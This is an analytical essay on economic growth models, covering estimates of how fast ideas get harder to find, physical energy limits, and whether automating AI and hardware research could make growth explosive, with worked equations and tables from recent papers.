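Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, look separately at how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. They matched patents to American firms of all sizes and found that patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending got about 20% more patents; by the 2010s, about 40% more. Growth in a firm's patents also predicted growth in its sales per worker at least as well as before. The part of growth unrelated to the firm's own patents declined, and Fort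 and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less from each other's ideas.

Their results are easier to reconcile with a high β than their title suggests. In their data, firms' patents predict fairly steady growth throughout the period, while research spending tripled. Bloom and colleagues call this pattern falling research productivity. It suggests that patents became cheaper to produce without making a given percentage of growth any cheaper.

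Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, dispute how research effort is measured. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people became researchers first, later recruits lowered the average ability. Researchers who leave for other work earn less than those who stay, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college.

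This dilution ends once the share of people in research stops rising, so Ekerdt and Wu don't count it as a permanent obstacle. Correcting for it makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. That is equivalent to dividing β by 1.85, because long-run growth is inversely proportional to β in these models. If the correction applied fully to Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1, β would be about 1.7.

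The estimate of β also depends on the value assumed for λ, the parameter for duplicated work. From steady growth we can estimate only the ratio of the two, so data that give a β of 3 when λ is 1 give 1.5 when λ is one half. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites reviews of earlier studies that found fairly strong duplication and only weakly diminishing returns to accumulated ideas.

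Erdil and colleagues also warn that often no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. This makes precise values of β hard to trust, though it doesn't mean research is useless. Choosing a case to study can also be difficult. Bloom and colleagues left out the falling price of light because they couldn't add up all the relevant research, from electric generators to LEDs.

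The evidence that β is above zero is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular value. For the whole economy, any β from about 1.5 to 3.5 seems defensible.

### Inventors who move further apart

In 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for a telephone patent on the same day. Overlapping claims like these once affected up to one in twenty American patents, but the rate has since fallen by more than 98%. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* argues that inventors now work on ideas that are further apart, and that this explains roughly 40% of the long-run decline in American research productivity.

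The paper compares the text of more than 11 million patents from 1836 to 2023. Inventions have become less alike according to a modern language model, but more alike according to an older method based on word frequencies. The paper relies on the language model because it was better at tasks such as recognising patents that examiners had judged to cover the same invention. The fall in collisions also supports this choice.

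In one model, inventors choose positions on a circle of possible ideas and sell to the firms closest to them. Every project has a fixed cost for education, equipment and assembling a team. When this cost rises, inventors need more customers to break even, so they move apart. The distance between them grows with the square root of the fixed cost, so quadrupling the cost doubles the distance. Each inventor then spends more on a bigger invention but learns less from neighbours.

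In the paper's data, research productivity fell by 5.6% a year between 1948 and 2015. Putting its main parameter values into its equations divides the decline approximately as follows:

| Source of the decline | Percentage points per year | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More inventors, each covering new ground | 1.3 | 24% |
| Larger projects to serve wider territories | 0.9 | 16% |
| Lower TFP growth as inventors move apart | 0.1 | 2% |
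| Each further improvement costing more | 0.9 | 16% |
| Higher fixed costs of starting a project | 0.8 | 15% |
| Remaining slowdown in TFP growth | 1.5 | 27% |

The first three rows add up to the 40%. Only the third, which is tiny, comes from a direct estimate of how distance affects productivity. The other two depend on the model, and the total ranges from 33% to 55% under different assumptions about how quickly fixed costs rise. The largest item counts as an effect of distance because a better tractor doesn't help a chemist, but an economist could instead call it the cost of inventing a wider variety of products.

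### The burden of knowledge

The rising fixed cost in this model comes from a 2009 argument by the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, whose growth models appear above). New inventors must first learn what earlier ones discovered, and there is always more to learn. He called this the burden of knowledge and predicted that it would lead people to make their first invention later, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams. Bloom and colleagues report that he found American inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and research teams were growing.

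Longer training alone can't explain much of the decline in research productivity. Someone who starts research at 25 and retires at 65 has 40 productive years. Starting at 30 leaves 35, a loss of one eighth. Larger teams could matter more. If a project that once needed one person now needs four, output per person falls by three quarters. Together, these two changes would reduce output per person by a factor of 4.6, far less than the 41-fold decline in research productivity.

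If every inventor had to master a whole field, the burden of knowledge would eventually stop progress, because learning would take an entire career. Specialisation prevents this by dividing the knowledge among more people, but it slows growth because each project needs more researchers and they spend more time coordinating.

### Parts that depend on each other

Products can similarly become hard to improve when their parts depend on one another. A lighter engine may require a new gearbox, which may not fit the frame. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) models how these dependencies affect a technology's cost as engineers try out changes.

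A simplified version shows why connections matter. Suppose d parts must change together, and engineers try replacements at random. Let c be the current cost of each part relative to its original cost. The chance that a random replacement is cheaper is c^γ, where γ measures how hard a single part is to improve. The chance that all d replacements are cheaper is c^(γ·d). If each success lowers the cost by a similar percentage, then after n attempts

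dc/dn ∝ −c·c^(γ·d)

which, after many attempts, gives

c ∝ n^(−1/(γ·d))

With γ = 1, the total number of attempts must rise by the following factors to halve the cost:

| Parts that must change together | Increase in attempts needed to halve the cost |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 times |
| 3 | 8 times |
| 5 | 32 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times |

If productivity A is 1/c, the first equation becomes dA/dn ∝ A^(1−γ·d), which is the idea production function with γ·d in place of β. Three interlocking parts would be enough to produce a β of 3. Complexity therefore slows growth but does not stop it. If attempts grow by 6% a year, cost eventually falls by about 6% a year when parts can change separately, but by only 2% when three must change together.

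The number of parts matters less than how they are connected. In the full model, the rate of improvement depends on the worst bottlenecks, and engineers can raise it by designing parts that interact less. This may be why chips improved so quickly despite having billions of transistors, most of them copies of a few designs. The model probably exaggerates how much connections between parts slow skilled engineers, who don't choose changes at random.

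### Which of these limits would bind machines?

The burden of knowledge is largely a human limit. Every new researcher has to learn a field from the beginning, whereas developers can train an AI system once and copy it. Training might become more expensive as knowledge grows, but developers could spread the cost over many copies. The copies would also be equally able, so expanding research wouldn't lower researchers' average ability in the way Ekerdt and Wu describe. A single system could cover many specialities, which would reduce the need for large teams.

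In the idea-space model, inventors move apart only because fixed costs rise, so cheaper training could also keep the distances between them constant if it held those costs constant. The paper adds that AI could raise growth by making it easier to adapt an invention for distant uses.

Machines doing research would still face interlocking parts and improvements that get harder to find, because these are properties of the problems. Better predictions could reduce the number of failed attempts, but someone would still have to pay for tests, as in Weitzman's model. Some tests also take a fixed amount of time. Testing a new variety of corn takes a growing season, however quickly a machine designs it.

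As a rough guide, the idea-space figures imply that removing only the higher fixed costs would slow the historical decline in research productivity from 5.6% to 4.8% a year. Also removing everything the paper attributes to distance would slow it to about 2.4%. On these figures, ideas would still get harder to find for machines free of human limits, though perhaps much more slowly.

### Energy and waste heat

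Physical limits work differently, because they cap how large something can get. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth must radiate into space. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts). The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grows at the rate g, the number of years until it reaches a limit is

ln(limit/current use)/ln(1 + g)

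If waste heat were limited to 1% of absorbed sunlight, energy use could rise to 1,220 terawatts, 61 times its current level. It would reach that limit in about 208 years at 2% annual growth (ln(61)/ln(1.02)) and in about 16 years at 30%.

| Limit | Multiple of current use | Years at 2% growth | Years at 30% growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waste heat equals 1% of absorbed sunlight | 61 | 208 | 16 |
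| Waste heat equals all absorbed sunlight | 6,100 | 440 | 33 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's entire output | 19 trillion | 1,540 | 117 |

The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Waste heat at the first limit would therefore warm the Earth by about 0.6°C, and by more once extra water vapour trapped some of the heat. At the second limit, the Earth would be about 50°C hotter.

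Solar panels on the ground mostly avoid this problem, since they collect energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. But then the supply of sunlight is the limit, and 2% growth would use all of it in the same 440 years. Further growth would mean moving industry into space.

### Can output grow without more energy?

Output measures value, so it can grow faster than energy use. A better medicine or computer program can be worth far more than the one it replaces without taking more energy to make. If the energy needed per dollar of output falls by 1% a year, output can grow by 3% while energy use grows by about 2%.

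Energy efficiency has limits too. Heating a litre of water by a given amount always takes the same quantity of heat, and erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. But people could keep shifting their spending towards things that need little energy.

It is less clear that output could keep growing forever without more energy. Suppose energy use stops rising while output grows by 2% a year for 440 years, to 6,100 times its current level. If energy accounts for 5% of spending today and its relative price doesn't change, its share would fall to less than 0.001%. A small group of people could then buy the whole supply. Competition for energy would probably raise its price long before that, making energy a weak link, an essential input that holds back the rest of the economy.

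### Accelerating towards a distant ceiling

A ceiling need not slow growth much until output gets close to it. To see this, add a ceiling K to the equation for hyperbolic growth:

dy/dt = a·y^(1+ε)·(1 − y/K)

When y is far below K, the last bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost purely hyperbolic. The percentage growth rate keeps rising until y reaches K·ε/(1 + ε), which is a third of the ceiling if ε is 0.5. With y starting at 1 and an initial growth rate of about 2%, the two waste-heat limits give these results, if energy use per unit of output stays constant:

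| Ceiling (multiple of current output) | Years of rising growth rates | Peak growth rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 61 | about 85 | 6% a year |
| 6,100 | about 99 | 60% a year |

Both ceilings allow decades of super-exponential growth, but only the lower one would keep growth from reaching 30% a year. If each unit of output needed less and less energy, both ceilings would be further away and growth would peak at a higher rate.

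The speed of light also eventually limits how fast a civilisation can grow by expanding into space. After t years, it can reach at most a sphere with a radius of t light years. If resources are evenly spread, the amount within reach grows with the cube of time, which is a growth rate of 3/t a year. After 1,000 years, that is 0.3% a year.

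## When automated research makes growth explosive

The loop between population and ideas broke when richer parents stopped having more children. AI could restore it, with machines taking the place of the extra people whom better farming once fed. Higher output would pay for more computers, the computers would run AI systems that do research, and the research would raise output further.

Computers can multiply much faster than people. Even at its fastest rate of growth, the world's population would have taken about 33 years to double. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. The computing capacity of these chips has doubled roughly every ten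 months for six years. Whether such a workforce would make growth explosive depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### Software that improves software

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given set of computers can do. With a fixed number of human researchers and suitable units,

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

so percentage growth slows for any β above zero. Now suppose that AI systems do a share f of the research tasks. Doubling S doubles the AI labour that the same computers supply. If this multiplies research effort by 2^f, then

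dS/dt = S^(1−β)·S^f = S^(1+f−β)

Growth is explosive only if f is greater than β. Even when AI does all the research (f = 1), the outcome depends on β:

| β | Growth of software efficiency | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | hyperbolic | 0.7 times |
| 1 | exponential | the same |
| 2 | linear | 2 times |
| 3.1 | slower than linear | 4.3 times |

AI that improves itself therefore doesn't necessarily cause explosive growth. Each improvement supplies more research labour but leaves harder problems to solve. Ord points out that this kind of model lets the number of AI systems doing research grow, but not their intelligence. Since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, he considers the model something of a lower bound.

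### Machines in both research and production

Much of this work builds on a 2017 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (the Joneses of the burden of knowledge and of the recipe model). They divided production and research into tasks and asked what happens as capital, such as computers and robots, takes over more of them. In the simple case that Trammell and Korinek restate, population is constant and

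Y ∝ A·K^α

(dA/dt)/A ∝ A^(−β)·K^ξ

Y is output, A is technology and K is capital. The exponents α and ξ measure how much capital contributes to production and to research, and they rise as machines take over more tasks. If people invest a constant share of output, K grows in proportion to Y, so K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the second equation gives

(dA/dt)/A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

Growth is hyperbolic if ξ/(1−α) is greater than β.

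With the usual estimates for the whole economy, fully automated research isn't enough to make growth explosive. If α is one third and ξ is 1, the left side is 1.5, below the β of about 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues estimate. Capital's exponent in production would also have to rise from one third to about 0.68.

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion with a slightly different model, in which automating research alone raises long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If population grows by 1% a year, technology would grow by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. They add that growth could be much faster for a while as the number of computers doing research rises rapidly, and that this could bring forward the automation of production.

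Automation could even slow growth by weakening the incentive to innovate. Aghion and his co-authors describe a case where a new technology takes two stages to develop and AI speeds up only one. Whoever succeeds at the other stage then has less time to profit before a competitor overtakes them, so firms invest less in that stage. The growth conditions in this section leave out this effect.

### Four sectors that feed each other

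β is high for economy-wide research but very low for research on chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) links the two in a model where progress in one sector raises research productivity in others. Better software and chips both increase the supply of AI labour, which can then improve software, chips and the rest of the economy. Higher output also pays for more computers.

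Let S be software efficiency, H the computing power that a dollar buys, A general technology and Y output. The amount of AI labour, E, is proportional to S·H·Y if spending on computers is a constant share of output. Writing g for growth rates,

g_E = g_S + g_H + g_Y

In each research sector, f is the share of tasks that AI performs. As in semi-endogenous growth, technology grows at the growth rate of research effort divided by β. If AI labour is the only input that grows, effort grows at f·g_E, so

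g_S = (f_S/β_S)·g_E

g_H = (f_H/β_H)·g_E

g_A = (f_A/β_A)·g_E

Output grows with general technology, with ordinary capital and with the share f_Y of work in production that AI performs. Once capital has kept pace with output,

g_Y = g_A/(1−α) + f_Y·g_E

where α is now the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, about one third. Adding up these effects gives the condition for explosive growth:

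f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)·β_A) > 1

The left side is the further percentage increase in AI labour that eventually results from a 1% increase. If it is above 1, each increase causes a larger one. The software and hardware terms come from technology improving itself, while the other two work through the money that higher output provides.

Davidson and colleagues use a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general technology. Full automation of each sector would then contribute 1 for production, 1 for software research, 5 for hardware research and 0.48 for general research. Dividing 1 by the relevant total gives the thresholds:

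| What AI automates, in equal shares | Total at full automation | Share needed for an explosion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production and all research | 7.48 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100%, which is only the borderline |
| General research only | 0.48 | no share is enough |

The thresholds are low almost entirely because of hardware. With β at 0.2, a 1% increase in research effort eventually improves chips by 5%. Using Ekerdt and Wu's correction for the falling average ability of researchers would raise the figure for general research from 0.48 to about 0.9, but the first threshold would stay at about 13%.

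Heavy use of AI in software alone does not meet the condition. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. If f_S were 0.26 everywhere, the other sectors would still have to contribute 0.74, and automating about 15% of hardware research would be enough to do that.

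Crossing the threshold isn't enough to make growth fast. If AI did 21% of hardware research and nothing else, ε would be only 0.01. With chips improving by 35% a year at the start, the singularity would be about 330 years away.

### A singularity within six years

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrate to trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. The left side of the condition is then about 1.32, including 1 from software and 0.25 from hardware.

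A rough calculation shows how the small amount of automation outside software matters. With β_S = 1 and fully automated software research, the growth rate of software efficiency itself rises at the rate g_H + g_Y. Suppose that software efficiency is growing 2.5-fold a year when AI takes over, chips are improving by 35% a year, and output would otherwise grow by 3% a year. Software efficiency would then double at these speeds:

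| Outside software research | At the start | After 3 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The number and quality of chips stay fixed | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Chips and output keep growing at their old rates | 9 months | 3.4 months | 7.5 weeks |
| AI also does 5% of the work in production | 9 months | 2.4 months | 2.4 weeks |

In the second row, growth is super-exponential but has no singularity. In the third row, extra AI labour raises output, which funds more computers, and efficiency becomes infinite shortly after year 6.

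This calculation leaves out the 5% automation of hardware and general research. Including it would bring the date forward. The calculation also assumes that extra output immediately becomes extra computers, which makes the date too early. By year 5, output would be more than doubling every year, and factories would have to turn it into chips just as quickly.

The calculation also depends on how tasks combine. A thousand times as much AI labour in 5% of production tasks raises output by about 41% (1000^0.05), even if the other tasks don't improve. The gain would be smaller if people can't easily do more of one task to make up for less of another. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

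### How hard is software to improve?

A β of 1 for software is exactly on the borderline for explosive growth, so a modest error in the estimate could change the conclusion. Researchers usually estimate λ/β, where λ allows for duplicated work. If AI does all the research, software can sustain explosive growth by itself when this ratio is above 1.

The simplest method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates of how fast the computing needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen, and gets 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold. Research effort, measured by staff numbers at leading AI companies, has grown by 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07.

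Tadepalli compares this estimate with one for chess programs by Erdil and colleagues, two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and one by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden.

| Estimate | Software | λ/β | Range | β if λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.20 |
| Tadepalli | language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.93 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.83 |
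| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 |

Only one of the five ranges lies entirely above 1. The newer estimates are more favourable to an explosion than the chess estimate, and they cover software closer to what AI companies want to improve. Chess is a narrow problem with fixed rules, so good ideas may run out sooner there than in AI research as a whole.

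Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. According to Trammell and Korinek, it relies on evidence that the computing needed for many AI abilities has halved roughly every year, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly, which puts the ratio of progress to researcher growth slightly above 1. But the result depends heavily on the choice of data. If we divide the same rate of progress by recent staff growth at the leading companies, the ratio is only about 0.8.

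The ratio may also understate λ/β because of recent staff growth. Dividing one growth rate by the other works only if both have been steady for some time, and Tadepalli's staff figures cover the hiring boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Efficiency depends on all past research, so it responds to a boom with a delay.

An error in the other direction arises because computing power grew at the same time as the workforce. Chan and colleagues note that some improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind modern language models), give large gains only when developers train models with a lot of computing. If computing stopped growing, the same researchers might achieve less. Ho and Whitfill's average λ across three fields is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would raise the speed of progress 2.6-fold. Since researchers normally duplicate some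 of each other's work, the estimate seems likely to include gains that came from larger computers.

Most estimates also measure how cheaply developers can train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how cheaply they can run it. Tadepalli's main source measures running costs directly, using the price of running freely available models on a test of graduate-level science questions. That source alone would give a ratio of 1.36, but it covers few models and a short period. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, which Tadepalli finds to be the largest source of uncertainty about a software-driven explosion.

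In the four-sector model, growth can be explosive even if software doesn't reach the threshold by itself. If the chess estimate is right, fully automated software research contributes 0.83. Automating 5% of the other sectors adds 0.32, which brings the total to 1.15 and makes growth explosive. If we instead use the bottom of Tadepalli's range, the total is only 0.77, which is below the threshold. The explosive result depends on the low β for hardware, which provides most of the 0.32.

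### Will chips stay so easy to improve?

Hardware's β of 0.2 comes from Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips, whose performance grew about five times as fast as research effort. Trammell and Korinek warn that this estimate holds only if the chip industry gained nothing from research elsewhere. Chipmakers have benefited from advances in optics, chemistry and software. If some of the improvement came from those fields, chip research achieved less on its own and its true β is higher.

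Some of those fields would advance too if AI automated their research, so the benefits from outside wouldn't all disappear. But general research has a much higher β, which makes it a weaker source of feedback. Raising hardware's β in the condition changes the thresholds as follows:

| β for hardware | Production and all research | Software and hardware research | Hardware research only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
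| 0.2 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 50% | 100% |

Under the pessimistic assumption that hardware's β is 1, fully automated software research with 5% automation elsewhere would give a total of 1.12, and growth would still be barely explosive. Adding the pessimistic chess estimate for software would lower the total to 0.95, and growth would eventually slow.

Chips also take time to design and make. Ord describes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI does all the work behind Moore's law. If computers double in speed in two years, the AI researchers running on them also work twice as fast. The next doubling then takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

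A feedback loop can produce a singularity only if the time each trip round the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero. If generations can't become shorter than some minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential but stays finite at every date, as in the stepwise TAP equation. Factories take years to build, and Chan and colleagues report that training a leading AI model can take three months or more. Both times could fall, but probably not to zero, so Ord expects that a strong feedback loop will normally produce super-exponential growth without a singularity.

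### Can clever researchers replace experiments?

AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for running AI systems. If software improves a thousandfold but the computers available for experiments stay the same, a much larger AI workforce may be able to run few experiments per worker.

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions. When σ is above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If both start out equally important, a thousandfold increase in AI researchers with no extra computing for experiments has these effects:

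| σ | Increase in research output | Largest possible increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 2 | 266 times | no limit |

If σ is below 1, an explosion driven by software alone must eventually stall unless β is below zero, meaning that ideas get easier to find. At σ = 1, such an explosion would require β below 0.5, because AI labour contributes only half of research.

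Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Tadepalli cites estimates from their work ranging from no substitution to easy substitution. When they measure computing by the number of calculations, they estimate σ at about 2.6. Calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so many more of them that computing seems able to replace staff.

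The result reverses if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. Researchers then need a certain number of near-full-size trials, which have become more expensive as models have grown. Companies spent more on them anyway, which suggests that staff can't replace them, and the estimate of σ falls to about zero. More efficient algorithms alone don't solve this problem. Chan and colleagues explain that these algorithms reduce the cost of experiments and of the final model by the same proportion, so if developers use the savings to train a more powerful model, the trials are still just as expensive relative to that model.

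Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second version, but neither estimate is strong. They had to guess some wages, and they assumed that every company had the same ratio of experimental to training compute that OpenAI had in 2024. If that ratio changed over time, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments can miss effects that appear only in large models, but researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. AI systems might get better at such predictions, choose experiments more carefully, or find improvements that need little testing. Each of these would let a larger workforce get more from the same computers.

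A shortage of computing power for experiments limits software progress more than it limits the full loop between research and output. If AI raises output, companies can buy more computers for experiments. The economy could still accelerate, but the speed at which factories can expand would limit it.

Real-world data could also be in short supply. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI systems may need information that comes only from economic activity, such as what people learn on the job. Research would then depend on the size of the economy as well as the number of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues expect this to matter less in AI research, where systems can test their own changes quickly, than in fields such as biology.

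### More researchers at once or faster research

Even with plenty of computers, some research has to happen in sequence, because the result of one experiment determines what to try next. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that if there is a limit to how much researchers can do in parallel, past growth rates alone can't show whether feedback would be explosive.

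A ratio of λ/β = 1.5 could mean that λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, or that λ is 0.15 and β is 0.1. Both pairs satisfy the condition for software alone, but a thousandfold increase in software efficiency raises its growth rate about 8-fold (1000^0.3) with the first pair and only 1.4-fold (1000^0.05) with the second. Trammell and Korinek discuss a model in which adding researchers can't raise the growth rate above a fixed maximum. In that model, growth could keep accelerating only if better technology raised the maximum, for example by making each experiment faster.

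In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine how much more productive AI must make research for progress to keep accelerating without more human labour or training compute. This avoids estimating each limit separately. In their rough calibration, Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive. The 15% refers to the company's total research output, not how much faster its staff finish their own tasks, since staff time is only one input.

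There is almost no evidence on that figure, because studies of AI's effect on productivity rarely relate the effect to how much the model improved. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists shortages of data, computing and experiments among the reasons an acceleration could fade, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how much their research output changes when they adopt a new model.

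## How unautomated tasks hold growth back

A thousand times as much AI labour in 5% of production tasks would raise output by 41% if AI could make up for the work it can't do by doing more of the work it can. But if production can't do without the other 95%, the gain may be only about 2%, however much AI labour there is.

Economists call such essential tasks weak links, because the slowest of them limits total output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

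### Output when every task is essential

The usual formula for output Y from several tasks is

Y = (α_1·Y_1^((σ−1)/σ) + α_2·Y_2^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y_i is the amount of task i that gets done and α_i is its weight. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. A task's term then shrinks towards zero as the task becomes plentiful, while the terms for the other tasks stay where they were.

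Suppose an economy has only two tasks, computing and care, and σ is 0.5. Both start at 1, with computing earning 20% of all income and care 80%. The formula becomes

Y = 1/(0.2/Y_1 + 0.8/Y_2)

If the amount of care stays at 1, more computing has these effects:

| Amount of computing | Output | Computing's share of income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.11 | 11% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 2.4% |
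| 1,000 | 1.25 | 0.025% |
| unlimited | 1.25 | 0% |

Most of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold increase. After that, computing is so cheap that almost all income goes to care. Unautomated tasks can also limit the gains from automation within a job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the many things radiologists do besides reading scans.

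In general, if tasks that earn a share s of income become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American output, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by about 2%. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the formula to all cognitive work, which they assume earns a third of income. With their preferred σ of 0.3, infinite productivity in that third would raise output by 19% (they round it down to 18%).

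| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of income | Output if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 2% | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The exact value of σ hardly matters for software, but it matters enormously once machines can do nearly everything.

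These figures leave out two effects that could make the gains larger. First, workers displaced from cognitive work can take other jobs. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, physical labour would double, and output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. Second, better software could speed up research and so improve the machines used for other tasks.

There is good evidence that σ has been below 1 in the past. In the two-task example, computing earns a shrinking share of total income as it becomes abundant. The same has happened in the United States since the dot-com boom. Computers' share of business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that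 σ must be lower than this, because firms also use machines for new tasks when they get cheaper, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other.

### What automation did between 1950 and 2023

Jones and Tonetti argue that the economy grew for so long despite weak links because machines kept taking over more tasks. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

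Nobody keeps statistics on how many tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to estimate this. For each industry, it listed at least 100 essential tasks that existed both in 1950 and today and that people could in principle do, such as engine assembly in car making. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at different dates. On average, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people therefore shrank by about 1.7% a year.

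Automating a task brings no immediate gain in this model, because firms switch when the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving while people hardly do. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a graduate today would probably not be much better at inverting matrices without a computer than a graduate in 1950. They estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

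They then calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Machines would have kept getting better at the third of tasks they already did, but those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell from about a third to almost nothing. In the March 2026 draft, TFP growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 is at least 87% lower in this scenario than it actually was.

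Jones and Tonetti caution in that draft that its numbers may change, and they released a newer version through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November 2026. They had already revised the loss to 87% of TFP growth, from essentially all of it in the January draft. The loss also depends on σ. With σ at 0.1, it is 57%. With σ at 0.5, it is 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen.

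An error in ChatGPT's estimates would matter even more. If automation was half as fast as estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, leaving little reason to think automation drove growth. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called their reliance on ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. Their account of how automation produces growth is convincing, but the 87% is a rough estimate.

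### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model to simulate future growth. New ideas improve machines, firms use them for more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They set the strength of this feedback to match two different histories.

In the first simulation, machines improve as they have in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13% higher than with constant growth.

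In the second scenario, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines' productivity grew at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people's. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people remain essential for some tasks. In a version that Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates this to 2040.

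If people always have to do even a few essential tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Yet in the first simulation, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over every task. Steady growth today is therefore poor evidence about whether growth will eventually explode.

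In the model, research uses the same goods as everything else, so a single process automates both research and production. The model therefore can't represent a world in which AI does all the work of improving AI software while people still do many other jobs. The software feedback loop would be strongest in that world, so the simulations may leave out an early acceleration in AI itself, even if their results for output are right.

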